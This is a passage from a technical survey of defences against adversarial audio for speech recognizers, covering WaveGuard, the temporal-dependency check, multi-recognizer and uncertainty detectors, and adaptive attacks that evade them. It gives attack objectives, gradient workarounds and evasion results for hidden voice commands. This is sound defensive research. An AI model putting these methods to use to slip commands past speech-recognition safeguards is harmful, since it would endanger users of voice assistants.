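5. Add the overlapping windows together.

The result should sound like a whisper, with recognizable vowels and consonants but no intonation. A perturbation remains only if it changes the weights, which describe the broad shape of the spectrum.

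The detector adds little delay. The slowest transformation, LPC, took 0.8 seconds on a processor that took 2.5 seconds to run DeepSpeech. The two transcriptions can run in parallel.

### Attackers who ignore the detector

Hussain and colleagues applied four attacks to the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice. The Carlini-Wagner attack targeted DeepSpeech. Two attacks by Qin and colleagues, one masking-based and one room-robust, targeted Lingvo. The fourth was a universal perturbation with a peak of 400, a single signal that garbles DeepSpeech's transcript of almost any recording. The table gives the AUC.

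| Transformation | Carlini-Wagner | Masking-based | Room-robust | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Rounding | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The universal perturbation was the hardest to detect because it distorts the original sentence instead of replacing it, so the two transcripts are more similar. With thresholds chosen on separate recordings, the detectors classified 83% to 92% of those cases correctly.

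LPC did much worse in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023), which tested four of the transformations on ten samples from each of several attacks. For the four attacks on speech recognition, resampling changed the transcripts of 27 of 40 samples and Mel inversion changed 24, but rounding changed only 4 and LPC only 2. The survey attributes similar failures of rounding and LPC to the strength of perturbations made to be played through a loudspeaker. SMACK, an attack whose output sounds like natural speech, withstood all four transformations in most cases. The samples are few, but they suggest that LPC's near-perfect scores depended on quiet, fragile perturbations.

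### Attacking both transcripts

An attacker who knows about the comparison needs x and g(x) to produce the same phrase. Hussain and colleagues wrote this into the Carlini-Wagner objective, with t for the target phrase:

minimize c · ‖δ‖₂² + c₁ · CTC-loss(x + δ, t) + c₂ · CTC-loss(g(x + δ), t), subject to max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The attack gives the two CTC losses equal weight (c₁ = c₂ = 1) and drops the penalty on the perturbation's size. In each of 5,000 steps, it moves every sample by 10 units in the direction that should lower the loss. Whenever both transcripts match the target exactly, it saves the perturbation and multiplies the bound by 0.8.

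The attack always ran the real transformation forward. Backward, it used a different gradient for each:

- **Rounding and filtering:** the identity, the simplest form of BPDA.
- **Resampling:** a differentiable version built on bilinear interpolation, because the identity led to loud perturbations.
- **Mel inversion:** a differentiable version of the whole chain, including the repeated phase estimates of Griffin-Lim.
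- **LPC:** a differentiable regression and filter, driven by exactly the same random noise as the defense.

The table shows the results on DeepSpeech. "Mean peak" is the average L∞ distortion over all recordings, including those where the attack failed. The two success columns count exact matches with the target phrase.

| Transformation | Bound ε | Mean peak | Loudness | Success on x | Success on g(x) | AUC |
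|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounding | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
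| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that transcripts from before and after the transformation tend to agree more closely for adversarial audio than for ordinary audio. The attacker has optimized for this agreement, so the detector tends to rate adversarial recordings as safer than ordinary ones.

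The attacker had to raise the perturbation by about 1 dB to defeat filtering, 13 dB to defeat resampling, and about 30 dB, a roughly thirtyfold increase in amplitude, to defeat Mel inversion or LPC. (The text of *WaveGuard* gives the figure for Mel inversion as 2,479 instead of 2,461.) At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak is about 18% of the recording's, which listeners would probably notice. Hussain and colleagues compare the perturbation with the noise of a quiet room but report no listening test.

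Rounding raised the distortion the attack needed by only 9 dB here, compared with 26 dB in Yang and colleagues' experiment, even though their rounding step of 256 was much finer. Their attack changed samples only by whole multiples of the step. BPDA can change a sample by any amount, so it can push a sample that is already near a rounding boundary across with a small change. If sample values are spread evenly, a peak change of 215 can push about two in five samples across boundaries spaced 1,024 apart. The recordings and success rates differ between the two experiments, but much of rounding's apparent protection probably came from the inefficiency of the earlier attack.

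### How much the Mel and LPC results prove

Hussain and colleagues first attacked LPC with the identity gradient, and the detector caught every example, even when they raised the perturbation bound to 16,000, where the perturbation is louder than the speech. The attack's failure was a sign of gradient masking rather than robustness. When they used a differentiable version of LPC in the attack, the detector's AUC fell to 0.21 at a mean peak perturbation of 2,167.

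The identity approximation fails because BPDA in that form assumes that g(x) is close to x sample by sample. Mel inversion and LPC preserve the sound of the words but replace the phases or the source signal, so the samples of g(x) no longer line up with those of x. A gradient computed for one waveform is then almost meaningless for the other.

The differentiable version may also give unreliable gradients for Mel inversion, because they may vanish or explode over the many rounds of Griffin-Lim. An attacker could try skipping those rounds on the backward pass. The mel spectrograms of x and g(x) should be similar even though the waveforms are not, so the attacker could compute the gradient with respect to the spectrogram of g(x) and apply it to the spectrogram of x. Hussain and colleagues do not report such an attack.

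Other results in the table also suggest that the search worked poorly. Against the undefended recognizer, the attack succeeded on every recording with a mean peak of 81. When it also had to get through Mel inversion, it produced the exact phrase from the untransformed recording only 34% of the time, even though it was allowed a peak of 500. Weighting the losses equally may have made the optimizer do worse on the easy goal without achieving the hard one. An attacker could adjust the weights for each recording, raising the weight of whichever loss is lagging, or run the attack for more than 5,000 steps. The published results include neither variation.

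These failures also affect the AUC, because at a bound of 500, more than half of the recordings counted as adversarial did not produce the exact target phrase even without the transformation. Most were close, with average character error rates of 11% for Mel inversion and 6% for LPC, but detecting an attack that has already failed is of little use.

The attack was also stricter than it needed to be. It lowered the bound only after the transcript of g(x) matched the target letter for letter, but the detector tolerates a CER of 0.33 for Mel inversion and 0.38 for LPC. For LPC at a bound of 1,000, the transcript of g(x) never matched exactly, but its average CER from the target was 0.29. An attack that required only that x produce the phrase and that the two transcripts be close enough to pass could have found quieter perturbations.

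For LPC, the reported distortion is also larger than was needed to break the defense. Hussain and colleagues call a defense completely broken when the AUC is 0.5 or less. The AUC was 0.77 at a peak distortion of 1,000 and 0.21 at 2,167, so it probably crossed 0.5 between the two, but they tested no bound in that range. *aaeCAPTCHA* nevertheless describes evasion as requiring a distortion above 2,000. The experiment shows only that one attack succeeded at that level.

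The fixed random seed, by contrast, helped the attacker. The defense and the attack used the same noise as LPC's source, so the attacker could tune the perturbation to that one draw. A deployed system could generate fresh noise for each recording and keep it secret. The attacker would then need EOT and probably a louder perturbation. Hussain and colleagues did not test this version.

They also ran a transfer attack, in which they took perturbations made against undefended DeepSpeech and scaled them up to peaks of between 1,000 and 8,000. The detector still had an AUC of 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because scaling makes a perturbation louder without optimizing it to survive the transformation. The adaptive attacks all aimed at a chosen phrase. An untargeted attacker could use any mistakes, as long as both transcripts contained the same ones, and might need less distortion.

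Hussain and colleagues designed both the defense and the attack. To their credit, they replaced a gradient that made their defense look perfect, and they raised the bound until the defense broke. But defenders have less reason than rivals do to keep improving an attack, and the results for Mel inversion leave plenty of room for a stronger one.

### Are sequence models harder to attack?

Adaptive attacks had broken most defenses of this kind for image classifiers. Hussain and colleagues suggest that speech is different because a recognizer outputs a sequence of characters. An image attack only has to give x and g(x) the same label, but a speech attack has to make their transcripts match at every character, and in a recurrent network each character also depends on other frames.

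This hypothesis is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. With the same recognizer and target phrases, an attack through the filter succeeded while being only 14% larger than the attack on the undefended model. If the sequence itself gave strong protection, the filter defense should have benefited too. The results vary far more with the transformation, and perhaps with the quality of its gradient, than the hypothesis would predict.

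A direct test would attack a one-word classifier and a full recognizer through the same transformation, using the same optimizer, and compare how much louder each attack had to become. Another test would compare targets of different lengths. The phrases in *WaveGuard* range from "hey google" to "hey google cancel my medical appointment", and if the hypothesis is right, the transformation should increase the distortion an attack needs more for the longer phrases. Hussain and colleagues do not break down their results by phrase length.

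### Later attacks

Nobody appears to have published an independent white-box attack on WaveGuard's Mel or LPC versions. Later researchers have mostly used black-box attacks not designed to evade the detector, and some of these still go undetected.

The attack in *Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2022) changes only the parts of a recording that are masked by louder sounds. One version raises each masked component to the hearing threshold and another deletes it, and both keep the original phases. When applied to every frame, the attack needs no gradients or queries and takes about three seconds. It is untargeted, and it raised DeepSpeech's word error rate on Common Voice to about 44%. WaveGuard's AUC against different versions was between 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than chance.

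In the same test, WaveGuard's AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was only 0.67, whereas Hussain and colleagues had measured 0.99 or more for every transformation. The choice of target phrases probably explains much of the gap. To make the comparison fair, Wu and Rajan used the garbled transcripts from their own attack as targets. These still contained many of the true words, so the transcript changed only a little even when a transformation broke the attack. *Catch Me If You Can* does not state which transformation the detector used, which makes the results harder to compare.

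The test exposes a weakness that no choice of transformation fully removes. WaveGuard checks whether a transcript changes, so it can miss a wrong transcript that stays the same. Deleting masked sound is not tuned to any recognizer's decision boundary, so a further small change may not undo its effect, and the recognizer can make the same mistakes before and after the transformation.

Targeted attacks can also produce the same transcript before and after a transformation. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) starts from a quiet copy of the spoken command and optimizes it against several public recognizers. On four commercial services, at least nine of ten commands still worked after resampling to between 10 and 14 kHz and back. A detector that compared the transcripts would have found the same command in both. This was not a test of WaveGuard,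 which resamples much more harshly, to 6 kHz.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* puts WaveGuard's processing in front of Whisper-small and transcribes only the transformed audio, so it measures repair rather than detection. The processing cut the word error rate under a PGD attack on LibriSpeech from 61% to 15%. Under the paper's own attack on speech features, the rate fell only from 75% to 57%. Under an older waveform attack designed to transfer between models, the rate after processing was 55%. Most words were wrong both before and after the transformation under the last two attacks. The detector's verdict would depend on whether the errors were similar in both transcripts, which the error rates don't measure.

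## Checking that part of a recording agrees with the whole

A detector can also leave the sound unaltered, transcribe the first part of a recording by itself, and compare the result with the start of the full transcript. Yang and colleagues presented such a detector at ICLR in 2019, in the same paper as their tests of rounding and smoothing. Words spoken in the first two seconds of a clip should come out much the same whether or not the recognizer receives the rest. An attacker's phrase may not, because the attacker tuned the perturbation to the whole clip.

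### The temporal-dependency detector

The method takes its name from temporal dependency, the correlation between consecutive stretches of speech. It works as follows:

1. Choose a cut point k, a fraction of the recording's length. Most of the experiments use one half.
2. Transcribe the whole recording.
3. Transcribe only the part before the cut, called the prefix.
4. Shorten the full transcript to the length of the prefix's transcript.
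5. Compute the error rate between the two, and reject the recording if it exceeds a threshold.

Yang and colleagues give these examples from DeepSpeech:

| Recording | Full transcript | Transcript of the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | then good bye said the rats and they went home | then good bye said the raps |
| Attack, short target | hey google | he is |
| Attack, medium target | this is an adversarial example | thes on adequate |
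| Attack, long target | hey google please cancel my medical appointment | he goes cancer |

Yang and colleagues' published code compares the two transcripts only up to the length of the shorter one. The ordinary recording has one wrong word in six, an error rate of 0.17, because the cut fell near the end of "rats". For "hey google" and "he is", both words differ, so the rate is 1. The character error rate ignores spaces, so it compares "heyg" with "heis" and gives 0.5. For the ordinary recording, it is 0.05.

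DeepSpeech reads each recording in both directions, so its output at any moment depends partly on later sound. Removing the second half therefore changes the network's output for the first half. The transcription of ordinary speech usually has enough margin over the alternatives to survive this change, but a minimal perturbation leaves its target transcription with too little. The frame shifts that Dörr and colleagues studied do not contribute to the effect, because the prefix and the full recording start at the same sample.

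With a cut at one half and word error rate, the AUC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. Character error rate gave similar AUCs of 0.916 and 0.933. A small recurrent network trained directly to tell adversarial from ordinary recordings reached AUCs of only 0.712 and 0.645. Moving the cut to four fifths raised the LibriSpeech AUCs to 0.955 for words and 0.969 for characters. However, the code compares only 50 recordings of each kind, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

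The detector also flagged every CommanderSong file, but Yang and colleagues give no false alarm rate for unaltered songs. They did not test the detector on the single-command classifier, because a one-second clip has little temporal structure to check.

The detector needs no training and works with any recognizer. But it checks only the words before the cut. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) gives the example of an attack that changes "Alexa, please call the doctor" to "Alexa, please call the doorman", which may produce a low error rate. If the cut is in the middle, the detector doesn't compare the changed word at all.

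### Three adaptive attacks by the designers

Yang and colleagues tried three ways to beat their own detector. They expected even an attacker who knows k to have difficulty, arguing that the process is not differentiable. This is true of comparing two texts, but the attacker can replace that comparison with CTC losses, as in any targeted attack. The gradient also passes through the cut in the recording, unchanged for the samples before it and zero for those after it, so the attacker does not need BPDA.

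**The segment attack** perturbs only the part of the recording before the cut. It succeeded on one of 50 recordings (2%) in each dataset. In one failure, the target was "this is an adversarial example" and the recognizer output "this is an adversarial losin ver". "Losin ver" is a remnant of "lost in reverie", which the speaker had said after the cut.

This attack is weaker than the ordinary one because the attacker has to make the recognizer drop the words in the second half without changing the audio there. Its failure is therefore unsurprising and is little evidence about the detector.

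**The concatenation attack** perturbs the two parts separately and joins them. In one version, the first part carries the start of the target phrase and the second part carries the rest. In the other, the first part carries the whole phrase and the second part should transcribe as silence. Both versions failed. In one example, the parts transcribed separately as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but the joined recording transcribed as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift".

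Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of how much temporal dependency matters, but a shift in the frames may be a simpler explanation. The attack on the first part mostly survived joining, while the speaker's original words came back in the second. DeepSpeech's frames are spaced 320 samples apart, so unless the cut fell on a multiple of 320, joining the parts shifted every frame in the second part and none in the first. Such a shift is enough to break a Carlini-Wagner example. Joining also gave the second part a new context. The experiment does not separate the two effects, but repeating it with cuts at multiples of 320 samples would.

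**The combination attack** optimizes the whole recording and its prefix together:

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · (CTC-loss(x + δ, t) + CTC-loss((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ))

Here t is the target phrase, (x + δ)ₖ is the perturbed recording up to the cut, and tₖ is the corresponding part of the target. The attacker can also use several cuts at once. The table gives the detector's AUC by word error rate, and lower AUCs are better for the attacker. In the last column, the defender picks a random cut between 20% and 80% of the way through the recording.

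| Attacker's cuts | Defender cuts at 1/2 | At 2/3 | At 3/4 | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| 2/3 | 0.932 | 0.611 | 0.956 | 0.879 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.536 | 0.942 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.873 |

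An attacker who knew the cut lowered the detector's AUC to about 0.6, but the AUC stayed near 0.95 when the attacker guessed wrong. The paper's summary table gives only the case where the attacker and the detector both choose the cut at random, with an AUC of 0.873 on LibriSpeech and 0.877 on Common Voice. Yang and colleagues conclude that the detector with random cuts appears robust in all cases.

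The fuller results do not support that conclusion. As the attacker added cuts, the AUC for a defender who chose cuts at random fell from 0.889 to 0.734. By then, random cuts protected the recognizer no better than a cut the attacker had prepared for, even though all five of the attacker's cuts were at one half or later and half of the defender's random cuts fall before one half.

The paper does not state whether the random attacker drew one cut per recording or a new one at every optimization step. A new draw at every step would amount to EOT and should have made the perturbation work for most cuts. The attacker's poor scores look more like the result of using a single wrong cut.

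### How Tramèr and colleagues broke it

Tramèr and colleagues chose this defense for their 2020 study because it was the only one they had seen at three leading machine-learning conferences that was not about image classification. They thought the combination attack looked almost exactly right, but they were suspicious because it did not always succeed even with no limit on loudness.

A clear recording of someone reading the target phrase would pass the detector as often as other ordinary speech, so the search must have missed solutions.

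The AUC of 0.607 for matched cuts also implies that a good share of the adversarial recordings still disagreed with their own prefixes. If the attack had made every prefix agree exactly with the full transcript, every adversarial recording would have had an error rate of zero. Ordinary recordings sometimes have higher error rates because of cut-off words such as "raps", so the AUC would have been 0.5 or less.

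Tramèr and colleagues attacked the version with random cuts, which they considered the hardest. Each round of their attack works like this:

1. Transcribe the current recording in full, and also its first 25%, 50% and 75%.
2. For each prefix, count the characters in its current transcript. If there are l of them, the first l characters of the target phrase become that prefix's own target.
3. Adjust the recording to lower the CTC loss of the full recording for the whole phrase and the loss of each prefix for its own target.
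4. When the full transcript matches the phrase and every prefix matches exactly too, lower the limit on the perturbation and continue.

The second step chooses the text that each prefix is trained to produce. Tramèr and colleagues use the beginning of the target phrase, even though the detector compares the prefix's transcript with the full recording's current transcript, because the full transcript is still wrong early in the search. Suppose the target is "open the front door", the full transcript currently starts with "then good", and the prefix gives "then goo". Training the prefix toward the current transcript would favor keeping "then goo", while the loss on the full recording pushes the same stretch of sound toward "open the". If the prefix is instead trained toward "open the", the first eight characters of the target, both losses push the sound toward the same text.

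The attack produced the target phrase and evaded the detector every time. The median L∞ distortion was 41 on the undefended recognizer and 46 with the detector, an increase of about 1 dB. Evading WaveGuard's frequency filter required a similar increase, while evading its Mel and LPC versions required an increase of about 30 dB. Because the prefix transcripts matched exactly, the detector would score these recordings as more consistent than much ordinary speech.

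Random cuts did not help the defender. Tramèr and colleagues hoped that preparing for three cuts would cover those in between, and it did, so they did not have to average over random draws. A cut at 60% gives the recognizer all the sound it gets at 50% and a little more, so a perturbation that works at both 50% and 75% probably comes close to working at 60% too. A random choice protects a system only if the attacker cannot prepare for all the likely outcomes at once.

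### Why nearly the same loss had failed before

Tramèr and colleagues first suspected that the problem with the combination attack was its weighting. The attack multiplies both CTC losses by the same constant c, but they expected a separate constant for each. They decided to add a second constant only if their own attack needed it. They report a successful attack that adds the losses with equal weight, so the shared constant is unlikely to be the main problem.

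Tramèr and colleagues' remaining explanation is a guess that something went wrong in adapting the Carlini-Wagner procedure, on which both attacks build. They know from experience that the original code is complicated and hard to debug. The procedure lowers the limit on the perturbation after each success. If the adapted code, for example, lowered the limit whenever the full transcript matched, without checking the prefix, it would keep producing recordings that the detector could catch. Outsiders can't check this from the public repository, which contains the evaluation script and the distance measures but no attack code.

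The matched-cut results are consistent with a weak search. As the attacker went from one cut to five, the AUC at one half rose from 0.607 to 0.736. Extra cuts make the problem harder, but Tramèr and colleagues later showed that solutions exist for all of them together. The optimizer evidently did worse on the first cut while it worked on the others.

The length of the prefix's target may also have affected the results. Yang and colleagues do not define exactly how they set this target, tₖ. If it was a fixed share of the phrase, such as half of its letters for a cut at one half, the attack had to place that many letters before the cut. Tramèr and colleagues let the length follow the prefix's current transcript, so the optimizer could place the letters wherever the sound made it easiest. Tramèr and colleagues do not test how much this contributed.

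Hussain and colleagues later attributed the attack's success to its use of several cut points. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues had used up to five cut points and still failed to beat the detector.

### Later attacks, most of them made for other reasons

Some attacks pass the detector without optimizing against it. In 2020, Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, introduced one that limits each change in proportion to the sample it alters:

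|δᵢ / xᵢ| < B

They set B to 0.2, so the attack can change each sample by at most a fifth of its value and leaves digital silence untouched. The perturbation's peak can reach −14 dB relative to the recording, but the loudest changes fall where the speech is loudest. Of 20 volunteers, 30% to 35% heard something abnormal in two of these clips, compared with 40% to 55% in the Carlini-Wagner versions, and nobody heard the hidden phrase.

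When the recording was cut at the halfway point, the detector's AUC against this attack was 0.524, close to chance. At four later cut points, the AUC ranged from 0.573 to 0.770. In one example, the full recording was transcribed as "transfer to bob ten dollars" and the first half as "transfer to bob".

Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to the preserved temporal structure of the waveform. They measure that structure by how closely the perturbed waveform correlates with the original, but the detector compares only text. They also attacked a different recognizer, Wav2letter+, which uses convolutional layers. Each of its outputs depends on a limited stretch of sound, so removing the second half of a recording should mainly affect the output near the cut. The transcript of the first half might then agree with the start of the full transcript under many attacks. The AUCs that Zhang and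 colleagues list for comparison are identical to those Yang and colleagues measured on DeepSpeech, so the comparison changes both the attack and the recognizer.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) tested the detector on 40 adversarial and 40 natural commands. The AUC was 1.00 against the paper's Occam attack and 0.68 against its NI-Occam attack. According to the paper, NI-Occam is harder to detect because it usually perturbs only a small piece of the audio, and splitting the recording does not disturb that piece. The earlier segment attack used a similar idea but had to keep the perturbation on one side of a fixed cut.

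The untargeted attack in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) deletes faint components of speech. It reduced the detector's AUC to 0.527 without taking the detector into account. Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, set out to evade the check because most adversarial audio shows weaker temporal dependency than ordinary speech.

The detector still works on newer recognizers against attackers who ignore it. *DistriBlock* (2023) used it as a baseline for another detector and measured AUCs between 0.86 and 0.98 against Carlini-Wagner examples on three recurrent recognizers and a Transformer. The range was 0.82 to 0.98 when the ordinary recordings were noisy, so background noise did not cause many more false alarms.

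### Other checks on segments

Tramèr and colleagues suggest a stricter check as an exercise for the reader, in which the defender transcribes the left and right halves separately, joins the two transcripts and compares the result with the transcript of the whole recording. This closes one gap because the comparison now includes words after the cut. It would probably also raise more false alarms, because a cut through a word can damage the end of one transcript and the start of the other.

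An attacker could add another CTC loss for the right half, aimed at the rest of the phrase. The failure of the concatenation attack is little evidence of whether this would work, because that attack optimized the halves separately and never checked the joined recording during the search. A joint search would include the joined recording at every step.

Checks on segments may also help against universal prefixes, short sounds that an attacker can place before any recording. Cutting off the end of a recording leaves the prefix in place, so the transcripts of the shortened and full recordings may contain the same errors. *GhostPrefix* (2026), which develops such an attack, instead proposes examining the opening segment. A server could look for a sound that recurs in the first second of many incoming recordings, since the attacker reuses the same prefix. It could also flag an opening whose energy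 or spectrum does not resemble the natural start of speech, silence or the expected background.

A third proposal is to add short clicks, claps or tones to the opening, which noticeably lowered the attack's success rate. Steady white noise barely affected the attack, which had already been optimized with EOT to withstand it. The reported drop comes from a prefix that had not been optimized to withstand these short sounds, and an attacker who expected them could include them among the random disturbances used in EOT.

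## Detection by model disagreement, uncertainty and trained classifiers

A defender can give the same recording, unaltered and uncut, to several recognizers and check whether their transcripts disagree. Other detectors examine the probabilities behind a single recognizer's transcript or watch for a suspicious series of requests.

### Several recognizers at once

In multiversion programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a supervisor compares the results while the programs run. Engineers use the method for software such as flight controls, because independently written programs seldom share a flaw. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to speech recognition. Their detector, MVP-EARS, works as follows:

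1. The recognizer under protection and one or more auxiliary recognizers transcribe the recording at the same time.
2. Software converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that different spellings of similar sounds do not count as disagreement.
3. It scores how similar the main transcript is to each auxiliary transcript, from 0 to 1.
4. A classifier accepts or rejects the recording on the basis of these scores.

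Zeng and colleagues used DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe as auxiliary recognizers to protect DeepSpeech 0.1.0. In one example, the speaker said "I wish you wouldn't" and DeepSpeech 0.1.0, the attacked recognizer, output "a sight for sore eyes". Google and Amazon transcribed the sentence correctly. DeepSpeech 0.1.1, which has the same architecture as 0.1.0, output "I wish you live".

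The test used 2,400 ordinary recordings, 1,800 Carlini-Wagner examples and 600 examples from a black-box attack. With one auxiliary, the detector was 98.9% to 99.7% accurate. With all three, it was 99.88% accurate, missing 0.21% of the attacks and falsely flagging 0.04% of the ordinary recordings. When Zeng and colleagues set a similarity threshold using only ordinary speech and no attacks, and allowed false alarms of up to 5%, each auxiliary alone caught at least 99.8% of the attacks.

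However, the auxiliary recognizer has to be accurate. With Kaldi, which made many mistakes on these recordings, detection accuracy fell below 80%. The detector will also probably miss an attack whose target resembles the spoken words, such as "unlock the door" in place of "lock the door".

### Attacks on several recognizers

An attacker who knows about the auxiliaries can include all of them in the objective:

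minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · Σⱼ lossⱼ(x + δ, t)

Here lossⱼ is recognizer j's loss for the target phrase t. The attacker can compute exact gradients for both versions of DeepSpeech, whose weights are public, but has to use substitutes or repeated queries for the commercial services.

Zeng and colleagues tried attacking two recognizers in sequence, using a finished adversarial example against Kaldi as the starting recording for an attack on DeepSpeech. The result fooled only DeepSpeech, and chaining attacks on the two DeepSpeech versions also failed. This is weak evidence that the recognizers are hard to fool together, because nothing in the later attack keeps the optimizer from undoing the earlier one. A joint objective would penalize that at every step, but they did not report an attack that used one.

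To prepare for attacks that fool several recognizers at once, Zeng and colleagues simulated them by combining similarity scores from their earlier measurements, without making any audio. If an attack fools both DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and Google, for example, their transcripts agree, so the similarity score looks like one from ordinary speech. A detector trained on real attacks caught only 30% to 65% of the simulated attacks that fooled three of the four recognizers. After training on these simulated attacks, the detector was 97.2% accurate, but its false alarm rate rose to 3.5%. The increase makes sense because the detector now has to react when a single recognizer disagrees, and every recognizer sometimes makes mistakes on ordinary speech.

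Every simulated attack failed to fool at least one recognizer. If an attack fooled all of them, their outputs would agree, and no classifier given only the similarity scores could distinguish it from an ordinary recording of the command.

Such attacks have become more plausible since 2018. The commands in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, for example, carry over from public recognizers to commercial services. Nafez and colleagues found that untargeted attacks also tend to carry over between a public model and its fine-tuned versions. A defender therefore gains less from using two recognizers built on the same version of Whisper than from using two unrelated ones.

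### Measuring uncertainty

A single recognizer can also show signs of an attack. Park and colleagues had found that the top character leads the runner-up by less in adversarial examples than in ordinary speech. Entropy measures this kind of indecision across all the possible outputs. For a frame in which the recognizer gives output i the probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

In a clear frame, a recognizer with only four characters might assign them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives an entropy of 0.17. In an attacked frame, it might assign 0.55 to the attacker's character, 0.35 to the one actually spoken, and 0.05 to each of the others. The entropy rises to 1.00, although the attacker's character is still the most probable.

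The detector combines the values from each frame into one score, such as their mean or maximum, and compares it with scores from ordinary speech. If the entropy scores of ordinary recordings average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the detector rejects a recording that scores 0.50, which is five standard deviations above the mean.

Other measures require several passes through slightly different networks. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of neurons on each pass. A Bayesian network draws its weights from a learned distribution. The defender can then measure the variance of the probabilities across passes, or the mutual information:

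mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If one pass assigns all its probability to "three" and another assigns all of it to "nine", each has an entropy of zero, but their average has an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is also 0.69. If both passes instead split their probability evenly between the two digits, the average again has an entropy of 0.69, but the mutual information is zero. The entropy of the average therefore rises with uncertainty within each pass as well as with disagreement between passes.

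Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, compared these measures on a small digit-sequence recognizer. They used 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial recordings, and took the highest entropy in each recording as its entropy score. The table gives the AUC.

| Network | Entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
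|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.989 | – | – |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.455 |
| Dropout, 100 passes | 0.978 | 0.498 | 0.637 |
| Bayesian, 5 draws | 0.988 | 0.794 | 0.667 |

Entropy worked about as well with one network as with many, so the extra passes added little. Reducing the bound from ε = 0.05 to 0.02 did not make the attack harder to detect, and entropy's AUC rose slightly for all four. But if the bound applies to samples that run from −1 to 1, even 0.02 allows changes of about 655 in 16-bit units, far more than many attacks need.

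The ensemble, dropout and Bayesian networks also transcribed fewer of the attacker's words than the single network did. However, the attack on them used the gradient from a single pass, because averaging gradients over several passes had weakened it. Däubener and colleagues attribute the weakening to the decoder that assembles the digits. But averaging is the standard way to attack a randomized model, so its failure may also mean that the attack was poorly tuned. The researchers did not try to evade the detector.

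### DistriBlock

*DistriBlock* extends the approach to full speech recognition in English, German, Italian and Mandarin. The detector takes six measurements of the probabilities at each time step:

- the entropy
- the largest, smallest and median probabilities
- two measures of how much the probabilities change by the next time step

The detector summarizes each measurement over the recording by its mean, median, maximum or minimum, which gives 24 possible scores. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to one score's values on ordinary speech and rejects recordings whose score is unlikely under that distribution. Other versions combine several scores by voting or feed all 24 into a small neural network. The detector adds about 20 milliseconds per recording, but it needs the recognizer's probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide.

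The best single score was the median probability averaged over time, with mean entropy nearly tied. The paper doesn't explain why the median worked so well. It may be because a confident recognizer assigns almost no probability to most of its vocabulary, so spreading even a little probability across thousands of tokens raises the median noticeably.

Across seven recognizers, this score averaged an AUC of 0.989 against the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.990 against a masking-based attack. When the ordinary recordings contained background noise, the average against Carlini-Wagner fell to 0.970. On the clean recordings, noise flooding averaged 0.896 and the temporal-dependency detector averaged 0.953.

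### The noise needed to evade DistriBlock

Entropy and the other measurements are differentiable, so the attacker does not need BPDA. The adaptive attack adds a penalty for a suspicious score:

minimize (1 − α) · attack loss + α · |s(x + δ) − s̄|

where s is the detector's score and s̄ is its mean on ordinary speech. The attack loss is the usual combination of recognition loss and perturbation size. The attack starts from a finished adversarial example and runs for another 1,000 steps.

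In the main version of this attack, α is 0.3 and the perturbation limit stays fixed for the first 500 steps. This version evaded the detector on all seven recognizers, but made the perturbation 19 to 41 dB louder. *DistriBlock* concludes that attacks either remain detectable or become noisy enough for a second check to catch them.

Results in the paper's supplement do not support this for every recognizer. One variant of the attack targets two scores at once, and another raises α by 20% after each success. The "quieter attack" columns show the variant that gave the lower AUC. Loudness is in decibels relative to the recording, and each AUC is for a detector that uses a single score.

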